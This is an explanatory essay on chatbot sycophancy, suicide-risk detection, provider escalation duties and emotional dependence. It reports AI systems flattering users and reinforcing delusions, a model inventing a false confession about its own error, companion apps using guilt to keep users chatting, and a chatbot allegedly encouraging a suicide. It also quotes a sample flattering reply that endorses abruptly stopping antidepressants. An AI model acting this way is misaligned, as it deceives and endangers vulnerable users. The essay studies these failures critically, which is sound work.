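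Someone who asks a chatbot whether she was unfair to her sister wants to know whether she was. If the chatbot would have said "no" whatever she had done, she hasn't got what she asked for, and she can't tell that from the conversation. This weakens the argument a provider might make that it would be paternalistic to refuse people what they choose. She would have a better claim to flattery if she had asked for it, for example by requesting a pep talk before an interview.

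### How agreement can build up a delusion

One flattering reply may keep a user from apologising to someone, but thousands of them can do much greater harm. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who had together exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. Every person's logs showed signs of delusional thinking. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a claim of sentience, and used another model to label every message.

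They noticed a common pattern in which the user offers an idea and the chatbot rephrases it, extends it, and tells him that it is unusual and has great implications. The user then builds on the enlarged version. For example, one user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, and the chatbot called this a huge potential angle in AI research and philosophy. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or his ideas in 37.5% of their messages. The chatbots also sometimes explained away evidence against a theory.

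Affection escalated in a similar way. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after others. This doesn't show that romance prolonged them, since a user who was already absorbed might both declare love and keep talking.

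Moore and colleagues put the share of the chatbots' messages that were sycophantic at over 70% in one place and over 80% in another. Both figures probably overstate the problem, because they include summaries of what the user said, a technique counsellors also use. The labelling model's labels matched human reviewers' about 78% of the time. Because the researchers selected people who had come to harm, the logs can't show how often ordinary users develop delusions. Brosnahan and Lipińska cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be hundreds of thousands of people. But that estimate doesn't show whether the chatbot use or the illness came first.

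Better evidence would have to come from the companies, and Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymized records of harm with independent researchers. In a post that Santa Clara University quotes, Adler warns that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

These delusions can begin with ordinary work. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist, and colleagues reviewed 17 cases from news reports and found that some people had moved from practical use to a consuming fixation (described in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Brooks followed the same course. ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times that his discovery was real, according to a review of such cases by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues.

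A friend with no training in mathematics would have told Brooks to show his work to a mathematician. The assistant should do the same when a user makes an extraordinary claim and is about to risk their savings or reputation on it. A provider could also have a second model assess the claim without seeing the conversation, since fifty earlier compliments in the context make another one more likely. An agreeable assistant could also strengthen beliefs that don't involve a supposed discovery, such as Maya's "nobody will ever want me again", by agreeing with them every night.

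### What the system got wrong

Since 2014, regulations in England have required hospitals to tell a patient when a serious error in her care has harmed her, apologize, and explain what they know. An assistant can meet a modest version of this duty. If it told a user that a court form was due on the 26th, and a document she later uploads gives the 16th, it should point out its mistake before answering her question.

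An assistant should be careful about explaining why it made a mistake. Brosnahan and Lipińska describe a user who asked a model to compute a SHA-256 hash, a standard code calculated from a piece of data. The model gave a wrong answer and blamed a mix-up with another hash in its "cache". When the user pressed it, the model said it had been lazy and had chosen a fast mode. Brosnahan and Lipińska say that no such processes existed. An invented confession sounds candid but is another falsehood, so the assistant should say what was wrong and what is right, and leave the cause to engineers who can investigate it.

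A sycophantic model may also admit to mistakes it never made. Georgetown Law cites research in which models agreed with false mathematical statements after users primed them. If Maya insists that the form is due on the 26th, the assistant should recheck the document and keep its answer if the document supports it.

The company also has mistakes to admit to its users. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update was unusually frank, but someone who quit a job on the updated model's advice would probably not have read the company's blog. Carmakers write to owners when they recall a car. Similarly, a provider that withdraws a model for giving harmful advice could show an in-app notice to everyone who had used that model for personal matters.

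### Whose interests it serves

Suppose Maya wants to buy her ex-husband's share of the house and asks the assistant to recommend a lender. If a lender pays the assistant's provider, she should know that before she reads the answer. Erickson describes a similar case, in which a user asks about small-business loans on a platform that payday lenders fund. The proposed test is whether a reasonable person would think the arrangement compromised the advice. Ownership can compromise advice too, so Grok, a chatbot from one of Elon Musk's companies, might remind users who ask about Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral. If a conflict is serious enough, the assistant could decline to answer and explain why.

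Disclosure has a poor record as the only safeguard against conflicts of interest. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers disclosed this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A chatbot may not respond to disclosure as those advisers did, but its user could still discount its advice too little. A provider that owes its users loyalty should therefore keep payments from influencing recommendations, and use disclosure for conflicts it can't remove.

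A company can have a conflict of interest even without advertisers. If it earns more when Maya keeps talking, it benefits when the assistant tells her she isn't using it too much. When she asks, the assistant should tell her that its maker may profit from her continued use, and then answer without regard to that profit.

### Candour and kindness

One of the experiments in Cheng and colleagues suggests that an honest assistant needn't be harsh, though many people worry that it would be. When the researchers varied the tone of the advice, flattery distorted people's judgment as much in a machine-like tone as in a warm one. The damage came from what the replies endorsed, so a provider can keep the warm tone and change the content.

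In 2000, the psychiatrist Walter Baile and colleagues published SPIKES, a widely taught six-step protocol for giving cancer patients bad news. The doctor finds a private setting, asks what the patient already understands, asks how much she wants to know, gives the facts in small pieces and plain words, responds to her feelings, and agrees on a plan with her. The protocol covers when and how to tell the truth, but doesn't permit the doctor to call a dangerous tumour harmless.

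Most of this works in text. Before assessing Maya's email, the assistant can ask what she hopes it will achieve. If she says she only wants to vent, it can listen without agreeing that her ex-husband is a monster, much as a doctor can respect a patient's wish not to hear the odds. But it can't postpone the truth if she is about to do something dangerous.

The assistant also knows less than a doctor with a scan in front of him. It has heard only Maya's side of her marriage, so it can't tell her whether her husband ever loved her. If she asks, the candid answer is that it doesn't know, which may also be kinder than a guess.

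### Two replies to Maya

Suppose that in week seven Maya writes that she has decided to stop her antidepressant tonight. She says that the assistant knows her better than her doctor does, and asks it to confirm that she is right. A flattering assistant might reply:

> It takes strength to listen to your own body, and nobody knows you better than you do. If the tablets aren't helping, you can trust that feeling. I'm so proud of how far you've come. I'll be here every night, and I'll keep an eye on you while you come off them.

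A candid one might reply:

> I don't think you should stop tonight. Stopping suddenly can make you dizzy and spoil your sleep, and the depression can come back, so people usually come off these tablets slowly with their doctor's help. You may be right that they don't suit you, and that's worth telling your doctor. I don't know you better than she does, because I only know what you've typed. I also can't check on you or call anyone. Last week you said you felt hopeless. Are you having any thoughts of killing yourself? If you are, please call a crisis line or someone you trust now, and tell me too. If you want to stop because of the side effects, I can help you write to your doctor tonight.

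The flattering reply sounds loving, but it endorses a risky plan and promises supervision that doesn't exist. If Maya believes the promise, she has less reason to tell her sister what she is doing.

In the candid reply, the chatbot disagrees in the first sentence, but it takes her complaint about the tablets seriously and offers to help with it. It tells her that it can't check on her or call anyone, which are the two limits that matter tonight, rather than announcing that it is an AI.

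Many users would probably give the flattering reply a thumbs up. A provider that wants the candid reply should therefore have clinicians rate pairs like this one, and give their ratings more weight in training than users' approval.

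## Detecting danger and bringing in another person

The candid reply asks Maya whether she is having thoughts of killing herself. If she says yes, she may need someone who can come to her in person. The provider then has to decide whether to offer her a phone number, alert a friend, show the conversation to an employee or call an ambulance. It also has to decide when to do any of this for people who never say they have such thoughts, and its software has to look for them among hundreds of millions of users.

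### How many users show signs of danger

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most detailed public estimates, each as a share of weekly ChatGPT users and as a share of messages. The last column of the table multiplies the user shares by 800 million, roughly the number of weekly users that the Australian Psychological Society reported at the time.

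| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The shares of users are higher than the shares of messages because someone in danger also sends plenty of ordinary messages. The definitions also differ. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some cases more than once. The two kinds of share are easy to confuse. Fraser and colleagues describe the 0.15% as a share of interactions, but OpenAI gave it as a share of users.

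OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to measure and that its estimates may change significantly. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce a figure of 0.1% even if nobody were in danger. The estimates could also be too low. The 0.15% leaves Maya out if her remark about hopelessness doesn't count as an explicit sign of planning or intent.

### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

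Suppose a provider with 800 million weekly users builds a detector for the 0.15% who are at risk. It flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99% of everyone else (its specificity). The sensitivity and specificity figures are invented, but many medical tests do worse.

The detector would flag 1.08 million of the 1.2 million people at risk and miss the other 120,000. It would also flag 1% of the remaining 798.8 million, or 7.99 million people who were in no danger. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who really are at risk, would be:

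1.08 million ÷ (1.08 million + 7.99 million) = 12%

About seven in eight flags would be wrong. If an employee spent ten minutes on each flag, the provider would need about 38,000 full-time reviewers. If each week's errors were independent, 41% of the users who were never in danger would be falsely flagged at least once within a year.

A specificity of 99.99% would cut the false flags to about 80,000 a week, raise the positive predictive value to 93%, and reduce the number of reviewers needed to about 4,800. This would be hard to achieve, because people who are not at risk also write novels about suicide, grieve for a brother, or say that they could die of embarrassment. A stricter detector will usually miss more people who need help. If sensitivity fell to 50%, it would miss 600,000 people at risk every week. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the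 unsafe conversations.

In this example, a second flag on the same person would raise the probability that she is at risk from 12% to 92% if it were independent of the first. In practice, the flags would seldom be independent, since a novelist whose writing triggers a false flag on Monday will probably trigger another on Tuesday. Asking the user directly avoids this problem because a novelist can explain what she is writing.

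### The record of prediction in medicine

Psychiatrists can't predict with any certainty who will attempt suicide, even when they know the patient, although the arithmetic so far treats "at risk" as a fact that someone could check. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre. He said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. In 2017, the psychologist Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from fifty years of research and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance. Under England's 2022 guideline on self-harm, clinicians should not use risk scales to predict suicide.

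The strongest predictor is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, but most AI systems have no access to that history. Maya's provider does have seven weeks of nightly conversation, which no clinician has. That record might improve prediction, but nobody should assume so without testing it against what later happened to users.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated in September 2025 that as many as 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves (ConsumerAffairs, *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*). He seems to have calculated this from population figures, since about 14,000 people die by suicide worldwide each week and about a tenth of the world's population then used ChatGPT. Even if all 1,500 were among the 1.2 million people with explicit signs, they would be one in 800 of that group.

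A provider doesn't need to predict a death before it responds, though. People who feel hopeless deserve attention even if they would have survived without it, and a gentle response does little harm if the detector was wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person is in danger, *B* the good that a response does if she is, and *C* the harm it does if she isn't. The response is worthwhile if:

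*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Suppose a kind question does 50 times as much good to someone in danger as it does harm to someone who isn't. The provider should then ask it whenever *p* is above 2%. If a police visit does only twice as much good as harm, the provider should request one only when *p* is above 33%. The detector that is right 12% of the time would justify asking the question but not sending the police.

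### A ladder of responses

The table lists six responses, starting with the least intrusive. A provider can combine them, and each new answer from the user is a reason to reconsider which to use.

| Response | Trigger | Consent | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly about suicide | Any sign of hopelessness, even an ambiguous one | She can decline to answer | It irritates someone who was only tired |
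| Staying in the conversation | She says yes, or avoids the question | She can leave at any time | The assistant replies badly, or she relies on it in place of other help |
| Offering a helpline | Any thoughts of suicide | She decides whether to call | She takes it as a dismissal and stops talking |
| Human review at the provider | A plan, an intention to act, or repeated flags | General notice in advance, and a clear message at the time | A stranger reads a harmless private conversation, or dismisses a real danger |
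| Alerting a contact she has chosen | A reviewer finds a serious concern | She agrees in advance, while she is well | The contact is asleep, out of date or part of the problem |
| Calling the emergency services | An attempt is under way or about to happen, and nothing milder will work in time | Often none | Officers frighten or hurt someone who was safe, or go to the wrong address |

Many people avoid asking about suicide because they fear planting the idea. In 2014, Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of this risk, and none found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts among participants who were asked. QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), a widely taught method, trains members of the public to ask whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves, persuade them to seek care and direct them to it. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested that chatbots might play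 this role, which requires no diagnosis.

If the answer is yes, the assistant should find out more before it gives a crisis number. Risk ranges from wishing to be dead, through thinking about suicide and planning it, to intending to act and making preparations. People can move in either direction within a single conversation, so an assistant that rated Maya "low risk" at eleven o'clock should still check for signs of danger in what she writes at midnight. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a system that ends the conversation and displays a crisis number isn't necessarily giving adequate support, and that cutting off a user in crisis may itself cause harm. Skilled clinicians acknowledge a patient's pain and gently question the belief behind it, for instance by asking what makes her think she is a burden. The assistant can do some of this while encouraging the user to call someone.

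How the chatbot offers the helpline also matters. In a "warm handoff", a clinician personally connects a patient with the next clinician. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research finding that this works significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Only displaying a number is closer to an electronic referral. The chatbot could make it more like a warm handoff by explaining what happens when someone calls, helping the user write her first text to the line, and staying in the chat while she waits for a reply.

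Emergency services can save someone who is already dying, but an unwanted visit can do serious harm. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that this kind of "active rescue" is often fraught, particularly for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear that a hospital will hold them against their will. If users expected an AI to send the police, some of those who most need to talk would stop talking to it.

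### What providers do now

Until 2026, the main choice for an adult on a general-purpose assistant was between a helpline and nothing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that began to reach users in May. It works as follows:

1. An adult user nominates one other adult, such as a friend or relative, in the settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role, and has a week to accept it.
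3. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages her to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app notification. It explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on doing so. It includes no details or transcript.

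Either person can end the arrangement at any time. The design handles consent well because the user chooses whom to alert while she is well, and is told before an alert goes out. The limited message also protects her if the alert is a mistake, since her sister would learn that something worried the reviewers but not what the user had written about her marriage.

The feature helps only people who set it up beforehand, and those with nobody to nominate may be in the most danger. An hour is also a long time once someone has decided to act, so the assistant still has to suggest a helpline or an ambulance in the meantime. There may also be too few reviewers. A team of 100 working full-time and spending ten minutes on each case could handle 24,000 cases a week, which is 2% of the 1.2 million people with explicit signs. If the feature became popular, OpenAI would have to hire many more reviewers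 or alert contacts only in the gravest cases.

Teenagers have had a similar system since September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and safety notifications are on by default, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. Parents receive a notification if reviewers find signs of a serious self-harm concern, or if OpenAI bans the teenager's account over conversations about violence. Parents can't read the conversations. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parents will be notified.

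In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI said it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but that this was better than staying silent. That is reasonable for most families, but an alert could endanger a teenager distressed by a violent father. OpenAI was still working out when to contact the emergency services if it couldn't reach a parent. According to ConsumerAffairs, Altman called doing so "very reasonable" for minors but said the policy wasn't final.

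Other companies did less to bring in another person as of February 2026, when Saltz and Leibowicz compared their published policies. Anthropic, which limits Claude to adults, used a classifier for suicide and self-harm that displayed a banner with crisis resources. It also ran automated checks for replies that agreed with a user's hopeless thoughts. If Google's filters rated a message as very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Gemini gave crisis resources and did not continue the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it did not refer such cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, although its reviewers could decide to report an imminent threat to somebody else.

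### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect others

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the University of California, told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians told the campus police, who detained him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim.

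The rule spread widely but unevenly. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 American states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it, and four that do neither. California put the duty into a statute in 1985. Since 2013 the statute has referred only to a duty to protect, which a therapist can meet by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

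*Tarasoff* also shows the limits of reporting a threat to the police. They knew about Poddar, but he still killed Tatiana Tarasoff, partly because nobody warned her to avoid him. A chatbot company often couldn't give that kind of warning, because many users who write about violence never name a victim.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month.

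O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers had considered banning it and reporting it to the police. They banned the account but did not report it because they did not identify "credible and imminent planning". After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

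The detector therefore worked, at least on the first account, and OpenAI had people review the flag, as many critics ask providers to do. The disputed decision came after that review. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

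According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI's criteria no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour help to assess difficult cases. OpenAI had begun this revision some months before the letter. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks on the thresholds its automated systems use. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes a process in which automated systems flag an account, trained staff read the flagged activity in context, and a smaller number of cases are investigated further. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

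Outsiders can't yet judge how well this works. O'Leary promised transparency about reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments and 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but it doesn't give the number of the company's own reports about violence. A useful account would include that number and how many of the reports the police thought were justified.

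The province sued in September, claiming that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the deaths (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Victims and their families have also sued. To prove causation, they would have to show what the police would probably have done with a report eight months before the attack. OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia's courts (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 3 December, a federal judge in California refused to keep the shooter's conversations entirely sealed (CP24, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

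Four days later, OpenAI moved to dismiss, arguing that it has no psychotherapist's duty to warn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, also reports the company's claim that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI is right that it wasn't treating her, but the argument for a duty can rest instead on the fact that its staff had read her conversations closely enough to ban her and to consider calling the police.

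### The 38 flags in *Gavalas v. Google*

Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, died by suicide in October 2025, and his father sued Google in March 2026. The father alleges that Gavalas had formed a romantic attachment to Gemini, and that the chatbot encouraged him to die so that they could be together. According to Lior's description of the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but the company never restricted or suspended it. No court has ruled on these allegations.

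If the number is right, how much it matters depends on what the flags meant. A flag for sensitive content might mark a sexual message or a violent story that has nothing to do with suicide. The detector may also have been repeating one mistake, as it would with the novelist. But more than one flag a day for five weeks is a strong reason for a person to look, and the review would have taken minutes. Suspending the account would have been a poor first response, since a man who believed he loved the chatbot might have grieved as if someone had died. A reviewer could have changed how Gemini spoke to him and tried to connect him with someone.

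### Whether companies should have a duty to protect

In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior argues that the reasoning in *Tarasoff* can extend to AI companies. A company that has special knowledge of a serious threat, and the means to act on it, should have to take reasonable steps. This duty would arise only after a system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the flag. Lior thinks it would fit companies more easily than therapists, who have to break a strict professional confidence to warn anyone. It would also let a court consider whether the company responded sensibly to what it knew, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

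False alarms are the most obvious problem, and Lior acknowledges that even trained therapists predict violence badly. Having a person review each case before it is reported would prevent many mistakes, though reviewers also disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A jury that knows how a case ended may think the danger was obvious, so a company that feared lawsuits might report far too many people. The law could reduce this pressure by protecting a company that reviewed a case carefully and recorded its reasons, even if its decision turned out to be wrong.

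Lior's argument from confidentiality is less convincing. American law protects what people tell a chatbot less strictly than what they tell a therapist, but weaker legal protection doesn't make people care less about their privacy. Lior recognises that a broad duty could encourage surveillance and give governments access to intimate conversations. It might even raise a problem under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, because a company that searches on the government's orders can count as its agent. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender quoted in Futurism, worried that lawyers who write about crimes for their work could no longer rely on confidentiality.

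Self-harm needs a different rule from threats to others, because a suicidal user is already in the conversation and the assistant can ask what would help, while the potential victim of an attack doesn't know about the danger and can't protect herself. Lior suggests that the duty might extend to self-harm, with warnings to the authorities or family members. But an unwanted police visit carries risks, so a duty to protect a suicidal user should normally require careful conversation and an alert to someone she has chosen. It should require calling the emergency services only when an attempt is under way or about to happen, the provider knows where she is, and nothing milder will reach her in time. If a medical or mental health crisis team can come, the provider should ask for one before asking for the police.

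A more serious flaw in the narrow version is that it gives companies a reason not to look for danger. If the duty arises only after people have reviewed a flag, a company can avoid the duty by reviewing fewer flags. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate blindness, but a company might still take that chance. The original rule in *Tarasoff* is better on this point because it covers what a therapist should have determined as well as what he actually determined. Statutes that require a crisis protocol also make it harder for a company to avoid looking altogether.

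A defensible duty would therefore require a provider to look for danger with reasonable care, have a trained person review the serious cases, and report credible threats against other people. It wouldn't require the provider to be right every time, or to send officers to everyone who sounds desperate.

### Which response fits Maya

In week seven, the provider should start with a direct question. If 1 in 20 people who ask about stopping an antidepressant after such a remark are in danger, as in the earlier example, the risk is 5%. That is above the 2% at which a kind question becomes worthwhile, but far below the 33% needed to justify a police visit. It also wouldn't justify telling her sister without her consent.

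If she says no, the assistant can return to her question about the tablets, and it needn't repeat the helpline number every night. If she says she sometimes wishes she wouldn't wake up but would never act on it, the assistant should keep talking, ask whether that has ever changed, offer the helpline, and help her tell her sister or doctor how bad things are.

If the user says she has a plan and intends to act on it tonight, the assistant should urge her to call a crisis line or the emergency number at once and to go where someone else is. A reviewer should see the conversation within minutes, and the provider should notify her chosen contact as soon as the reviewer confirms the danger. If she writes that she has already begun and then stops replying, and the provider knows where she is, it should call an ambulance.

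A contact can help only if Maya has already named one. An invitation sent in week seven might sit unread for days, so the assistant should suggest the feature in week two or three, when she has begun to confide in it but isn't in crisis. If she set it up while she was married, the contact may still be her husband. Once she mentions the divorce, the assistant should ask whether she wants to choose someone else.

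## Limiting dependence and ending a service responsibly

Maya talked to the assistant every night for weeks before she mentioned hopelessness, and the habit may have been doing her good. Dependence can be healthy, as it is for a widower who rings his brother every evening. It becomes a problem when someone sees less of other people because of it, is distressed when the chatbot is unavailable, or keeps using it after deciding to stop. The provider has to distinguish such a user from one who is relying on the chatbot to get through a difficult period. The provider also decides when the service changes or ends, and the more users depend on the service, the more care the provider owes them when that happens.

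### Relief in the short term

Talking to a companion chatbot can make people less lonely over a day or a week. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that one session reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a second experiment, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over seven days. Feeling heard explained the relief better than the chatbot's conversational skill did. Because the experiments were controlled, they support the claim that the conversations caused the relief, but they can't show what happens over several months or whether users who feel less lonely become less likely to ring a friend.

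*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion improved more than students who didn't. In another study it covers, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have helped. A designer therefore can't assume that a regular user is being harmed, but shouldn't treat the chatbot as equal to a friend.

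### What the longer studies support

The best-known longer trial came from OpenAI and MIT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. On average, participants ended slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

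People usually quote the finding that participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. But nobody was assigned to spend more time. Someone whose marriage collapsed during the second week might have become lonelier and talked for longer as a result. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the preregistered questions, which concerned voice and topic, not time spent. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, so the results are little guide to the effects of talking to a chatbot for three hours a night.

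In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to control how strongly it sought or avoided a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but the gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth. Those versions also left people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew. They brought no measurable benefit to mental or social health.

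About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. That figure means little by itself, because ordinary fluctuations in ratings would produce this pattern in some people. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, and it implies one extra person with the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or one for every 11 if they also discussed emotional subjects instead of politics. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, and the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level.

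In the trial most relevant to Maya, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 people who used ChatGPT mainly for work to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell slightly more in the 14-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference remained two weeks after the break ended. That group also saw more people in person and worked no less. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked the chatbot. An assistant can apparently displace human contact even when its user only wants help with a task.

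General mood and well-being didn't improve, however, and 42% of the 14-day group's written answers reported little or no change in their social lives. Participants knew which group they were in. The 14-day group was also more likely to finish the study (86% compared with 74% of the other group), although reweighting the data to account for this difference gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

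The evidence covering a full year is only correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and resurveyed 439 of them about 12 months later. Heavy users at the start tended to use chatbots more for companionship later, whatever their original purpose. People who stayed heavily engaged reported lower well-being, which the researchers attributed mainly to spending less time with others in person. But they measured engagement, in-person contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so isolation may have led to the chatbot use rather than the reverse.

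The trials therefore support three causal claims: a conversation can relieve loneliness for a while, a chatbot designed to build a relationship with its user increases attachment, and two weeks without AI slightly reduces loneliness among established users. They don't show that long sessions make people lonely.

### Recognising harmful reliance

Session length alone is a poor sign of dependence. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion users, found that session length was linked to loneliness only indirectly, through problematic use, such as use a person can't control. One group, which the survey calls "fulfilled dependent users", scored about as high on problematic use as a group of lonely users, so contentment doesn't rule out dependence.

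The assistant could look for changes in what Maya says and does. If she cancels dinner with her sister to keep talking, the chatbot is displacing a person. If she panics after an hour's outage, that would show distress at its absence. If she writes that she must sleep but is still typing at two in the morning, several nights in a row, she may be losing control over her use. Each sign has innocent explanations, since her sister may be difficult company and divorce keeps people awake, so the assistant should ask her about what it notices.

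Week three would have been a good time for the assistant to mention that the user had been talking to it most nights, ask whether that was helping, and suggest two evenings off to see how she felt. If she was happy to take the break and saw a friend, nobody would need to worry. The same suggestion would be risky in week seven, just after she had mentioned hopelessness, because it might remove the only place where she was speaking openly.

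### Manipulative farewells

Some companion apps pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested six popular apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.AI. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and say goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells, the apps replied manipulatively 37% of the time. Some replies appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?"), while others offered a secret or a selfie, or described physically holding the user back.

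In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is large partly because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The audit can't show whether a company wrote these lines deliberately or its model picked them up in training, but in either case the company can find them by testing its product and remove them.

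Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship*, an advocacy report, puts average daily use of Character.AI as high as 93 minutes, 18 more than TikTok. It also cites internal Replika research which found that heavy users tended to be struggling with things such as trauma, job loss or divorce. A company that rewards its staff for minutes of use is therefore likely to get many of those minutes from people like Maya.

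### Design choices and what they cost

| Design choice | What Maya would notice | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Session breaks | After an hour late at night, the assistant suggests stopping and offers to continue tomorrow | Fewer advertisements and paid extras, and a weaker habit of subscribing |
| Prompts towards other people | It offers to help her write to her sister | Some conversations move to a person for good, and clumsy prompts annoy users |
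| No guilt at parting | It says goodnight and stops, and never sends a message saying it misses her | The extra messages that guilt would have produced |
| Success measured by users' lives | An occasional short survey, which she can skip, about loneliness and control over her use | Surveys, month-long tests, slower releases and a harder story to tell investors |

Honest farewells probably cost a company the least of these measures. In the final experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticize it to others, and clingy or coercive language had the strongest effect. A company will miss that loss if it counts only the messages users send that day.

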